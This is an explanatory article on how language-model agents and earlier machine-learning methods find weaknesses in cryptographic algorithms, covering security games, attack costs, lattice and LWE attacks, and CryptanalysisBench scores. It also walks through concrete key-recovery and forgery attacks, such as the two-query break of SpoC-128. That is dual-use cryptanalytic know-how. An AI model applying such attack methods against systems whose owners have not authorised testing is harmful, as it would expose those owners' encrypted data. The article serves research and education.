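# AI-driven cryptanalysis: how language-model agents search for mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

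## What an attack on a cryptographic algorithm has to show

Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret, reveal tampering and prove who sent them. Designers need it because nobody knows how to prove that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. People trust such a cipher because capable attackers have tried for years to break it and failed. Until recently, those attackers were a small group of human specialists.

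In 2026, language models also began to find attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, then a candidate for a US signature standard, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 191 algorithms and obtained several previously unpublished attacks. The importance of any such result depends on what the attacker achieved, what help they had and what resources the attack required. Cryptographers have fairly exact terms for each of these.

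### Primitives, design flaws and implementation bugs

A primitive is a basic algorithm from which engineers build secure systems. A block cipher such as AES uses a secret key to turn a fixed-size block (16 bytes for AES) into unreadable data, and the same key reverses the process. A hash function needs no key and condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Authenticated encryption hides a message and attaches a tag, a short string that lets the receiver detect any change.

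Ciphers and authenticated encryption require both sides to already share a key. Key exchange lets two strangers agree on one over a public channel. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A browser typically uses all of these to open a secure web page, within a fraction of a second.

An algorithm can fail in two quite different ways. An implementation bug is an error in one program. Among the reference programs that Fluri and colleagues tested, one skipped the authentication check whenever the input was empty, and a correct program for the same algorithm would have resisted the attack. A design flaw lies in the algorithm as specified. The hash function CRUNCH has no closing step after the last block of a message, so anyone who holds the hash of one message can carry on the computation and get the hash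 of a longer one. Every faithful program inherits that weakness. (There is a grey zone. The specification of LIMA, a key-exchange candidate, never tells programmers to reject odd encodings of a number, and all five models exploited the gap.)

Programmers can patch a bug in one library, but a design flaw affects every system that uses the primitive and may expose old traffic that an eavesdropper has stored. Anthropic's models had found bugs in several major cryptographic libraries before the 2026 attacks on the algorithms themselves.

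### Security games

Cryptographers define a successful attack as a win in a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a secret key at random. The attacker knows the full algorithm but not the key, and sends queries to an oracle, which answers those the rules permit. The attacker then submits an answer, and a fixed test decides whether it is a win.

A toy cipher encrypts a single decimal digit using a key of two digits, *a* and *b*. It adds *a* to the digit, replaces the result with its entry in a public table, then adds *b*, keeping only the last digit after each addition. The table replaces the digits 0 through 9 with 3, 7, 0, 9, 4, 1, 8, 2, 6 and 5, in that order.

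Suppose the challenger has picked *a* = 3 and *b* = 7. In a chosen-plaintext game, the attacker can choose any message and see its encryption, so it requests the encryptions of 0 and 1. For 0, the oracle computes 0 + 3 = 3, looks up 9, adds 7 to get 16, and returns the last digit, 6. For 1, the same steps give 4, 4 and 11, so the oracle returns 1.

The attacker sees only the 6 and the 1. It could try all hundred keys, but it needs to try only the ten values of *a*, because each one determines *b*. If *a* were 0, for example, the table would turn the message 0 into 3, and *b* would have to be 3 to produce the 6. That key would encrypt the message 1 to 0, but the oracle returned 1, so *a* is not 0. Of the ten candidate keys, only the true one passes this test.

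This is key recovery, with two queries and ten guesses instead of a hundred. If the digits are replaced with 64-bit numbers, the key has 128 bits and the same shortcut takes about 2^64 guesses instead of 2^128, plus perhaps an extra query to rule out false matches. In the toy cipher, the choice of messages makes little difference. If the attacker had queried 1 and 2, the key *a* = 4, *b* = 0 would have fit the answers as well as the true key, and a third query would have shown which key was right. Against real ciphers, the choice matters a great deal. In differential cryptanalysis, for example, the attacker picks pairs of messages that differ in a set way and follows how the difference spreads through the cipher. The rules deliberately favor the attacker, because a cipher that resists attack under them will also resist attackers who can do less.

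In a forgery game, the attacker may request valid tags or signatures on messages of its choice, and wins by producing a valid one for a message it never submitted. Fluri and colleagues report several authenticated-encryption schemes whose tag does not depend on the length of the message. As a result, two different messages can share a tag, and the attacker needs only one query to produce a forgery.

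A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Finding one for a hash of *n* bits takes only about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, because every new hash can match any of the earlier ones. A hash function therefore needs 256 bits of output for 128 bits of security against collisions, as Valsorda notes in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*. The internal state of the hash function Khichidi-1 can shrink to a single 32-bit word, so about 65,000 attempts should produce a collision.

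A colliding pair or a recovered key is a witness, a concrete output that anyone can check by running a short program. Some games instead end in a guess between two answers, such as which of two messages the challenger encrypted, so a single win proves little. Fluri and colleagues play such games 20 times and require at least 17 wins, which random guessing would achieve about one time in a thousand.

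### What an attack costs

Cryptanalysts measure an attack by its time (the number of basic operations), data (the number of texts the attacker must obtain) and memory, and write each as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the figure, so half of 2^128 is 2^127, not 2^64. For a cipher, the benchmark is exhaustive search, which means trying every key, and by convention any method that takes fewer operations counts as an attack. Aumasson (2020) points out in *Too Much Crypto* that a method that inverts a 256-bit hash function in 2^230 operations is therefore an attack, though nobody could ever physically carry it out.

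Hardware speeds help show how large these exponents are. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025) lists a rate of 2^34.64, or about 27 billion, AES-128 keys per second for one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The machines on the Bitcoin network together computed nearly 1.1 zettahashes per second, or close to 2^70 hashes, in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). Dividing by these rates gives the following times.

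| Operations | Where the number occurs | One RTX 4090 | Bitcoin network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^38 | Smallest version of HAWK, after the 2026 attack | 10 seconds | Under a billionth of a second |
| 2^64 | The same version, before the attack | 22 years | A sixtieth of a second |
| 2^89 | The 2026 attack on seven-round AES | 730 million years | 6.5 days |
| 2^128 | Every key of AES-128 | 4 × 10^20 years | 10 billion years |

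These figures are rough because Bitcoin machines compute only one hash function and cannot run AES, and because one attack's "operation" may take much more computation than another's. In practice, the attack on the smallest version of HAWK took a server a few hours, not ten seconds.

Exhaustive search is easy to divide among machines. Valsorda calculates that, at five nanoseconds per key, a 64-bit search would take one processor nearly 3,000 years but 65,536 processors only 16 days. Such a search is a practical danger because GSM and GPRS phone connections can still depend on 64-bit keys, and Tezcan and Leander estimate that 11 graphics cards could find one in a year.

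Going by the row for 2^89, a rich enough attacker might finish the computation for breaking seven-round AES in a week, but the attacker would also have to persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. At the Bitcoin network's rate, that encryption would take around 1,200 years, and the resulting blocks would fill 2^109 bytes. Aumasson estimates that all the hard drives shipped in 2016 could hold about 2^72 bytes.

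Aumasson also objects to the way papers compare attacks with exhaustive search. Suppose an attack on a 128-bit key takes time 2^100 and memory 2^99. On paper, that is 2^28 times faster than trying every key. But anyone able to build that much memory could instead build 2^28 processors, split the keys among them and finish in the same time, with resources to spare. Published figures also tend to leave out the time a computer takes to fetch data from random places in a huge memory. An attack that is a few bits better than exhaustive search on paper may therefore have no advantage in practice.

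An attack is practical if someone can run it, and running it produces a witness, a result that others can check. A theoretical attack beats the best earlier method on paper but takes too much computation to run. Theoretical attacks vary enormously in how much computation they need, so Aumasson proposes finer labels. A 256-bit cipher is "attacked" if an attack takes 2^220 operations and "wounded" if it takes 2^100, because a further improvement could make the attack practical. At 2^80, the cipher is "broken".

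An asymptotic attack is shown only to become faster than earlier methods as keys grow without limit. Suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* steps for keys of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(*n*/2 + 300). The new attack is vastly faster for huge keys, but slower until *n* passes 600. At *n* = 128 it takes 2^364 steps. A purely asymptotic claim is meaningless for AES, because its sizes are fixed. Public-key schemes have adjustable sizes, so asymptotic results are informative for them, but it is hard to tell whether the advantage begins anywhere near the sizes in use. That question arises for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two recent US standards for key exchange and signatures.

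### Why cryptanalysts attack weakened ciphers

Most ciphers repeat a scrambling step called a round. AES-128 has ten rounds and the toy cipher has one, but adding rounds to the toy cipher shows how repetition can make a cipher harder to attack. With two rounds, it adds *a*, looks up the result, adds *b*, looks up the result, and adds *a* again. An attacker can still guess *a*, undo the final addition and lookup, and work out *b*, so ten guesses are enough. A third round appends another lookup and another addition of *b*. Because *b* is now added twice with lookups in between, guessing *a* no longer isolates it, and this attack is no better than trying all hundred keys.

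The work needed to attack real ciphers also rises steeply as rounds are added. Fluri and colleagues put the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. If each operation counts as one key trial, the graphics card above would finish the first attack almost instantly, the second in 41 seconds and the third in more than a trillion years.

Cryptanalysts can rarely find a weakness in a full-strength cipher, so they work on reduced-round versions. This work yields techniques that might later extend to more rounds. It also measures the security margin, which is the gap between the number of rounds that someone can attack and the number in the standard. Margins vary widely. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list reach 7 of 10 rounds for AES-128 and 7 of 20 for ChaCha, but 29 of 31 for Present-80, a cipher for small devices.

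Aumasson considers a reduced-round attack a negative result presented as a positive one, because the researchers failed to break the full cipher and only broke one more round than last time. He sees this as good news for the cipher's designers. He finds an algorithm with no published attacks more worrying, because perhaps nobody has looked for one.

The history of AES mostly supports Aumasson's view. The best attack on six rounds took 2^72 operations in 1998, 2^44 in 2000 and about 2^40 in 2024. On the full ten rounds, the best attack he cites takes 2^126.18 operations, against 2^128 for exhaustive search, but he thinks it would take more work in practice than exhaustive search. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew the opposite lesson in 2009 and wanted AES-128 to have 16 rounds. Aumasson proposed nine in 2020. So far the boundary for AES-128 has stayed at seven rounds, which favours Aumasson's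 view but doesn't prove it. Attacks do sometimes reach all the rounds of a cipher. An attack on full MISTY1, an international standard with 64-bit blocks, takes 2^70 operations, but the attacker must first obtain the encryption of every possible block.

### Lattices, learning with errors and the NIST competitions

Ciphers can have a messy design, but public-key schemes need a mathematical problem that is easy to pose and hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's public-key schemes. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography, and many of them are based on lattices.

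A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, it consists of every point that can be reached from a starting point by taking whole numbers of steps along two arrows. Many pairs of arrows produce the same grid. A short pair nearly at right angles makes it easy to find the grid point nearest to a given spot, but with a long, almost parallel pair, the obvious rounding method can give a point far from the nearest one. Short arrows are easy to find in two dimensions, but no known method finds them in a feasible time in several hundred dimensions, so a designer can publish a long set and keep a short one as the secret key.

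Learning with errors is a related problem in which an attacker tries to recover secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. For example, if the secret numbers are *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, and results are remainders after division by 17, then 4*x* + 7*y* gives 13 and 2*x* + 9*y* gives 0. The published results are 14 and 16, each off by one. Solving the published equations exactly gives *x* = 13 and *y* = 14, far from the secret values. Trying every combination is easy with two unknowns but infeasible with hundreds, and the best general attacks recast the problem as a search for a nearby or short point in a lattice.

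Plain learning with errors requires large keys because each of several hundred equations has several hundred unrelated coefficients. A structured, or module, lattice saves most of that space and speeds up arithmetic. The designer stores a few rows of coefficients and derives the others by shifting those rows cyclically and flipping some signs. This creates a symmetry that an attacker might exploit. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, asked in a talk, "Does module structure introduce weaknesses?", and listed special cases of the lattice problem behind HAWK that earlier work had solved and HAWK had avoided.

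Most of the schemes that models have attacked come from competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST invites proposals, publishes them and lets cryptographers attack them over several years. It eliminates candidates in stages called rounds, which are unrelated to the rounds of a cipher, and turns the winners into federal standards. The AES competition ran from 1997 to 2000. NIST later held competitions for the hash function SHA-3 and for lightweight authenticated encryption, and its post-quantum process has been under way since 2016.

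Surviving a long competition is weaker evidence of an algorithm's strength than it looks. SIKE, a key-exchange candidate, reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum process before researchers found an attack that runs in an hour on a laptop. In 2022 NIST asked for additional post-quantum signatures. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the nine. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its designers.

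### Language-model agents

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a command or a program, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents.

In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, an agent gets an algorithm's source code, its documentation and, in the standard setting, two hours. It picks one of the available security games and queries a challenger that runs in a separate container, so the agent can't read the key from memory. It must then submit a script that wins the game on its own against newly generated secrets. Anthropic's harness for the HAWK work ran several agents in parallel, let them exchange messages, and gave them access to Python, the algebra system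 Sage and published papers.

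## How cryptanalysis was done before language-model agents

Before 2026, people did nearly all the thinking behind an attack. A cryptanalyst read the algorithm's specification and earlier attacks on similar designs, then formed a conjecture about where the algorithm might be weak. If the conjecture held up in a written analysis, the cryptanalyst derived an attack from it and programmed it, often against a weakened version of the algorithm first. If an experiment failed, the cryptanalyst usually went back to the conjecture. Otherwise, the cryptanalyst estimated the resources the attack would need against the full version and wrote a paper that other specialists could check.

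It is hard to say how long each step took, because papers often give an attack's running time to the minute but rarely the hours spent developing it. A partial record exists for SIKE, the key-exchange candidate that Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, the attack grew out of a failed project. A literature search then turned up a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, and the attack followed within a day or two.

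SIKE's secret key is a route through a network of elliptic curves, where each step is a map from one curve to the next. The public key gives the last curve and shows where the route sends certain points of the first. Kani's theorem describes when a two-dimensional object made by joining two elliptic curves splits into two curves again after a chain of maps. The attacker guesses part of the route, uses the published points to build such an object, and follows the chain. The object splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong, so the attacker can recover the route piece by piece. For a route of 100 steps with three choices at each, that would take a few hundred tests instead of 3^100.

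Decru wasn't sure the method would work until he and Castryck ran it on a computer. The run took about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to Communications of the ACM's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidate Cracked*. Others then had to translate the program from Magma, a licensed algebra system, into the free system SageMath. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* includes a section on learning Magma.

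The hard part of the SIKE attack was connecting SIKE to a theorem that had been in print for 25 years. One case can't show what is typical, and SIKE probably makes the later steps look easier than usual, because an attack that finishes in an hour needs little of the analysis of computing resources that a theoretical attack depends on.

### What solvers automate

Software already did much of the searching. A SAT solver takes yes-or-no variables and conditions on them, and either finds values that meet every condition or shows that none exist. A cryptanalyst can describe several rounds of a cipher in this form, with variables for the bits, and use the solver to look for a pair of messages whose difference follows a certain path through those rounds.

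Mixed-integer programming is useful when an analyst wants to minimize a quantity. In AES, a difference between two messages spreads unpredictably only when it enters one of the cipher's lookup tables, and each table it enters multiplies the probability of a given path through the cipher by at most 2^-6. A solver can search for the path that enters the fewest tables. Over four rounds the minimum is 25, so no single path has a probability above 2^-150, which is too small to exploit because there are only 2^128 possible blocks. The designers of AES proved this by hand, but many ciphers have a less regular structure and need a solver.

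People still had to choose the type of weakness, write the conditions, simplify them until the solver could finish, and work out how to use a likely path to recover the key. If the solver found nothing, that ruled out only the type of path they had described.

For lattices, the main tool is lattice reduction, which replaces long, nearly parallel vectors with shorter ones that generate the same grid. The usual algorithm, BKZ, works on one block of vectors at a time and repeatedly finds the shortest vector within the block. Larger blocks give better results but take far longer. *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs* (Pulles and Vié) describes the free programs: fplll for small blocks, G6K for blocks of roughly 60 dimensions and up, and the lattice-estimator, which predicts how much computation known attacks would need.

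A predicted attack still has to be implemented and tested. According to the lattice-estimator, modest hardware could break some forms of learning with errors whose secrets are mostly zeros, but no efficient open-source program did this until Pulles and Vié wrote one. They also mention incorrect security estimates for a related attack and suggest that tests on small instances might have caught the errors.

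### Neural distinguishers

Solvers look for patterns that a person has already described. A neural network can learn patterns from examples, but for a long time few people expected this to work on ciphers. In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2019), Gohr, of Germany's federal information security office, quotes Bruce Schneier's view that neural nets do not work well "in the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography", and then presents a counterexample.

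His target was Speck-32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Each round splits the block into two 16-bit words. It rotates the left word by seven bits, adds the right word, and mixes in part of the key. It then rotates the right word by two bits and combines it with the new left word.

Gohr generated a few million samples, some real and some random. For each real sample, he took two messages that differed in one particular bit and encrypted both with a reduced-round version of Speck. He trained the network to tell the resulting pairs from random ones. According to *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), the input is a grid of four words by 16 bits. The first layer turns this into 32 features for each bit position, residual blocks (layers whose output is added to their input) process the features, and the final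 part classifies the sample as real or random. The training script in *deep speck*, Gohr's published code, uses ten residual blocks.

The conventional distinguisher for comparison uses a table of how likely each output difference is. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Rounds of Speck | Conventional table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
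| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

For five to seven rounds, the network outperformed the table after a few minutes of training on one graphics card. For eight rounds, ordinary training failed, so Gohr trained the network in stages of increasing difficulty.

A slight advantage in telling real pairs from random ones can reveal a key. The attacker guesses the key of the last round, undoes that round, and checks whether the network now rates the pairs as more likely to be real. In tests on nine rounds with 64 message pairs, the network ranked the correct last-round key first 35.8% of the time, against 13% for the table. Gohr also found that the scores for wrong keys gave some information about which bits were wrong, so his program could move towards the right key without trying every key.

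Gohr extended the attack to 11 rounds by putting two more rounds in front and choosing pairs of messages whose difference had a fair chance of turning into the one the network was trained on. The attack took an average of 15 minutes on one thread of a desktop processor, equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions. The best earlier attack took 2^46 with a similar amount of data. Gohr says he defined the learning task, designed the attack and worked out how to extend it to more rounds by hand.

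Other cryptographers later found that Gohr's network was also exploiting differences inside the last few rounds, which the conventional table ignores. They then used these differences to build a distinguisher that was about as accurate as the network but didn't need a neural network.

Neural methods have since reached 13 rounds of Speck in a practical attack. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list is a conventional one on 14 rounds, which takes about 2^60.6 operations, too many to run in practice. Recent work has mostly studied small ciphers. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) applies the approach to two other ciphers with 32-bit blocks, and the 2026 work on quantization aims to reduce the computation needed to run Gohr's type of network. Neither line of work has come close to breaking a full-strength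 standard cipher.

### Transformer attacks on learning with errors

*SALSA* (2022) applied a different kind of network, the transformer, to a different problem, learning with errors. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, but *SALSA* trained one on numbers instead of text. Each learning-with-errors sample is one slightly wrong equation, with a list of coefficients **a** and a result *b*, given as a remainder modulo *q*. The training task was to predict *b* from **a**, using samples that all shared one secret.

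To extract the secret, they compared predictions for related inputs. Suppose every secret number *s*ᵢ is 0 or 1, and the attacker adds *q*/2 to the *i*th coefficient. The true result changes by

*b*′ − *b* = (*q*/2)*s*ᵢ + a small error (mod *q*).

The result barely changes if *s*ᵢ is 0 but shifts by half the modulus if *s*ᵢ is 1. The predictions of a reasonably accurate transformer will show the same shift on average, so the attacker can recover the secret one position at a time.

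The first results, from SALSA, were limited to secrets of at most 128 numbers, all zeros except for three ones. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones in 128 positions, and Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* that exhaustive search could have found every secret SALSA recovered. The attack also needed millions of samples with the same secret, more than an eavesdropper could expect to collect.

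Later versions ran BKZ on the samples first. This shrinks many of the coefficients, so the sums wrap around the modulus less often, which makes them easier for transformers to learn. PICANTE (2023) recovered secrets with 60 nonzero numbers out of 350, and VERDE (2023) recovered secrets with 63 out of 512. FRESCA then recovered secrets of length 1,024. By April 2026, Alfarano and colleagues had recovered secrets with 75 nonzero numbers out of 512, for which exhaustive search would take about 10^91 attempts.

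That figure depends heavily on the modulus. BKZ leaves the first coefficients almost unreduced, and earlier transformer attacks failed if more than three nonzero secret numbers fell in this "cruel" region. Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight by training on more data and repeating examples. With a 41-bit modulus the region is small, but with a 28-bit modulus it covers 228 of the 512 positions, and the largest secret they recovered had only 12 nonzero numbers. By comparison, the smallest version of ML-KEM has a 12-bit modulus and about 350 nonzero numbers out of 512. Sparse secrets matter mainly because they save time in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

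Preparing the datasets with lattice reduction also took around 42 million processor-hours, or nearly 4,800 years on one processor, whereas training a model took about five days on one graphics card.

In a 2025 benchmark, researchers working on these attacks concluded that the transformers beat the standard "primal" lattice attack, but that Cool & Cruel, a related attack without machine learning, did better still. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues replied in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (2026) that the standard attack had been poorly tuned. They showed that Cool & Cruel was a case of an attack published in 2017, and argued that SALSA's model appeared to be doing implicitly what a known type of lattice attack does explicitly.

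Karenin and colleagues then ran Guess + Verify, a variant of the primal attack. It picks some positions of the secret at random and guesses that nearly all of them are zero. This leaves a smaller lattice problem that is quick to check. On one of the benchmark's problems, Guess + Verify succeeded in five of six cases within six hours, using one server with a single H100 graphics card. Cool & Cruel had succeeded in two of ten cases and needed at least 28.1 hours on a cluster with 256 older V100 cards. Because the hardware differs, they also compared Cool & Cruel with a simpler primal attack on the same machine. On a smaller problem, the primal attack succeeded ten times out of ten and Cool & Cruel succeeded eight times.

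This is strong evidence against the claim that transformers had overtaken classical attacks, at least for the very sparse secrets in the benchmark, which had between 11 and 25 nonzero numbers. It doesn't settle whether they had done so for the denser secrets of April 2026. Alfarano and colleagues compare their largest recovered secrets with those of earlier transformer attacks and Cool & Cruel, but not with those of Guess + Verify.

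### Early tests of chatbots

Gohr's network and the SALSA models could each do only the task they were trained on, whereas chatbots could attempt to break any cipher. Researchers began by giving chatbots encrypted text to decipher.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tested large language models on 501 texts encrypted in nine ways. Without worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 98% of the texts in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, and 96% of those in Morse code. It recovered only 1% of those in the Vigenère cipher, which varies the shift according to a keyword, although people learned to break that cipher in the 19th century. It recovered none of the texts encrypted with AES or RSA.

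The zeros for AES and RSA are less informative than they look. The AES texts used full-strength encryption with a random key, so a human expert would also have scored zero. The RSA modulus was 3,233 (53 × 61), and a short program given that number could find the private key instantly. But the models had to answer in text, within 1,536 tokens (word fragments), and could not run programs.

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, gave models three examples of a cipher in use and asked them to decrypt a new text. The best overall score, again from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 45.14%. On the Vigenère cipher, no model exceeded 7.25%. Some models decrypted part of a sentence and filled in the rest with plausible synonyms, which doesn't work when every character has to be right.

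In *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026), Mothukuri and Parizi concluded from this kind of evidence that language models "fail comprehensively at algorithm-level cryptanalysis". They blamed the models' architecture and did not expect more data or larger models to solve the problem. They cited CipherBank for a score of 0% on AES, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but CipherBank tested none of these. Its nine ciphers were all either classical or made up for the test.

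Their theoretical arguments were more serious. One was that transformers cannot reliably carry out long chains of operations, which a cipher requires. Another was that an almost-correct key gives output that looks as random as any other wrong key's, so the network gets no training signal for getting close. These are reasons to doubt that a network could decrypt AES by itself, but they don't rule out a model reading a specification, spotting a flaw and writing a program that exploits it, leaving the long chain of operations to the computer. Gohr had also shown that wrong keys do give useful signals when the cipher has few enough rounds.

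Mothukuri and Parizi expected progress from systems that combine neural networks with symbolic checking, but they thought most cryptanalysis lacked a mechanical way to verify results. For practical attacks, though, a program can test whether the recovered key works. Four months later, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, and Fluri and colleagues reported new attacks that such programs had checked.

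## Choosing a target: what current models can and cannot break

A capable agent could try to break any of hundreds of published algorithms, but most attempts would fail. The best evidence on which ones would succeed comes from CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark that Anthropic helped build so that others could study how well language models do cryptanalysis. Fluri and colleagues used it to test five models in July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5. The attacks on HAWK and AES came from the earlier Mythos Preview (The Hacker News, 2026), so the scores don't describe the model behind those attacks.

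Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, and an Anthropic model ranked first. A program determines every win, so there is little room for favouritism in the scoring. The choice of models was less even, because safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests, and the researchers had access to Mythos 5 only through their Anthropic colleagues.

### How the benchmark works

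The 191 algorithms are real designs, and nobody planted their weaknesses. Designers submitted 183 of the algorithms to NIST competitions: 15 block ciphers, 50 hash functions, 55 authenticated-encryption schemes and 63 post-quantum schemes. The other eight are mostly widely used ciphers, such as ChaCha.

Tier 1 contains 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 for which Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack, apart from four whose known attacks run too slowly for Tier 1. Because a Tier 2 algorithm may have no practical attack at full strength, they also made three weakened versions of each, with fewer rounds or smaller keys. They designed the easy version to take about 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break, the medium one 2^40 to 2^60, and the hard one 2^60 to 2^80.

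An agent's finished attack script can run for two hours on eight processor cores. At five nanoseconds per operation, that allows about 2^43 operations. The easy versions fit within this limit, but most of the medium range and all of the hard range do not. If a model breaks a hard version, either it found a better attack than expected or the version was weaker than intended.

A separate challenge set covers AES, ChaCha and five small ciphers. Each has the largest number of rounds for which a theoretical attack is known, but these attacks require too much computation to run.

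Because the final test uses newly drawn secrets, a script that recovers a 128-bit key needs only one win. For yes-or-no games, the pass mark is 17 wins in 20, which a script that only guesses would reach 0.13% of the time. Of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, one has 20 right answers, 20 have 19, 190 have 18 and 1,140 have 17, for a total of 1,351 passing patterns. With a pass mark of 16, a guessing script would pass 0.59% of the time.

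The stricter pass mark matters because the benchmark has about 600 tasks, counting each weakened version separately, and each model attempted every task twice. With this mark, a model that submitted only random-guessing scripts would get just one or two false wins on average. The stricter mark also rejects some real attacks. A script that answers correctly 90% of the time would pass in 87% of cases, but one that is right 75% of the time would pass in only 23%, even though cryptographers would consider 75% accuracy a serious break.

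### The scores

A task counts as broken if either of the model's two attempts succeeded. The last column shows how many Tier 2 schemes each model broke in at least one version.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength | Tier 2 schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 37 |
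| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 61 |

Models acquired this ability recently. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 Tier 1 schemes and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, but Sonnet 4.6 broke 34.

All five models broke 24 of the Tier 1 schemes. In each case the weakness was visible in the source code before the agent sent any queries. Many of these schemes were authentication tags that ignored the message's length, or hash functions with too small an internal state. Others relied on a supposedly hard problem that ordinary algebra could solve. In the public-key scheme SRTPI, each bit of the decrypted message is the XOR of a fixed set of ciphertext bits, sometimes flipped. An attacker can use the public key to produce as many pairs of messages and ciphertexts as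 it likes, then solve a system of linear equations for the decryption rule.

For each model, about 78% of the Tier 1 breaks exploited a flaw in the design, and the rest exploited errors in the reference code. The models mostly noticed the same weaknesses, and their ranking depended on how often they could turn one into a working program. Mythos 5 broke five schemes that no other model broke. For those, it wrote its own linear algebra for the problem instead of passing everything to a general solver.

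### Full-strength breaks with no known attack to copy

Together, the models broke 14 full-strength Tier 2 schemes, but only two of these had a flaw in the design, so the total is less impressive than it looks.

Two more, LIMA and DAGS, had gaps in their specifications. LIMA has loose rules for encoding numbers. DAGS uses one hash function for three purposes without telling programmers to keep the inputs distinct. A programmer can follow the DAGS specification exactly and still leak information that the designers meant to hide.

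The other ten breaks exploited bugs in the reference code. In EMBLEM, for example, a routine returned an uninitialized value and filled a public matrix with zeros. In the hash function Twister, the code advanced a pointer in the wrong unit, so it skipped parts of the message. Looking for such errors is a good strategy when any kind of break would count as success.

The clearest design flaw was in SpoC, an authenticated-encryption scheme from NIST's lightweight competition. Its larger version, SpoC-128, has a 256-bit internal state. Encryption starts by loading the 128-bit key and a nonce, a number that should differ for every message, into this state. A fixed public function called a permutation then scrambles the state several times. Between scramblings, the scheme mixes in the message and outputs ciphertext. Anyone can run the permutation backwards, so the key is safe only if no outsider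 learns the whole state.

The attacker makes two queries with nonces of its choice. The first encrypts an empty message with no associated data (unencrypted data that the tag also protects). Here SpoC-128 leaves out the permutation that should come right after the key is loaded, so only one permutation runs before the tag is output, and the tag reveals half of the state. The second query encrypts a single block. The ciphertext is that block combined with the other half of the state, so the attacker, who knows the block, can recover that half. The attacker then runs the permutation backwards once on the full state and reads off the key.

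In a version with decimal digits, suppose the nonce is 4 and the key is 8, so the state starts as 48. The permutation multiplies the state by 7 and keeps the last two digits, which turns 48 into 36. The first query returns the tag 6, the second digit of the state. In the second query, the attacker encrypts the digit 5 and gets 8, so the first digit must be 8 − 5 = 3. Multiplying by 43 undoes multiplication by 7, because 7 × 43 = 301, which ends in 01. The attacker computes 36 × 43 = 1,548 and keeps the last two digits, 48, which contain the key, 8.

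Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two queries. Earlier published attacks targeted the permutation, and they either worked only when it had fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against SpoC's smaller version. The models found a flaw in how the scheme uses the permutation, so making the permutation stronger wouldn't prevent the attack.

The other design flaw was in KINDI, a lattice-based key-exchange scheme. The sender encrypts a random message with the receiver's public key, and both sides derive a shared key from that message. In a chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker can alter a ciphertext and observe how the receiver reacts. In the usual defence, the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation, the receiver re-encrypts the decrypted message and rejects the ciphertext if the result differs from it.

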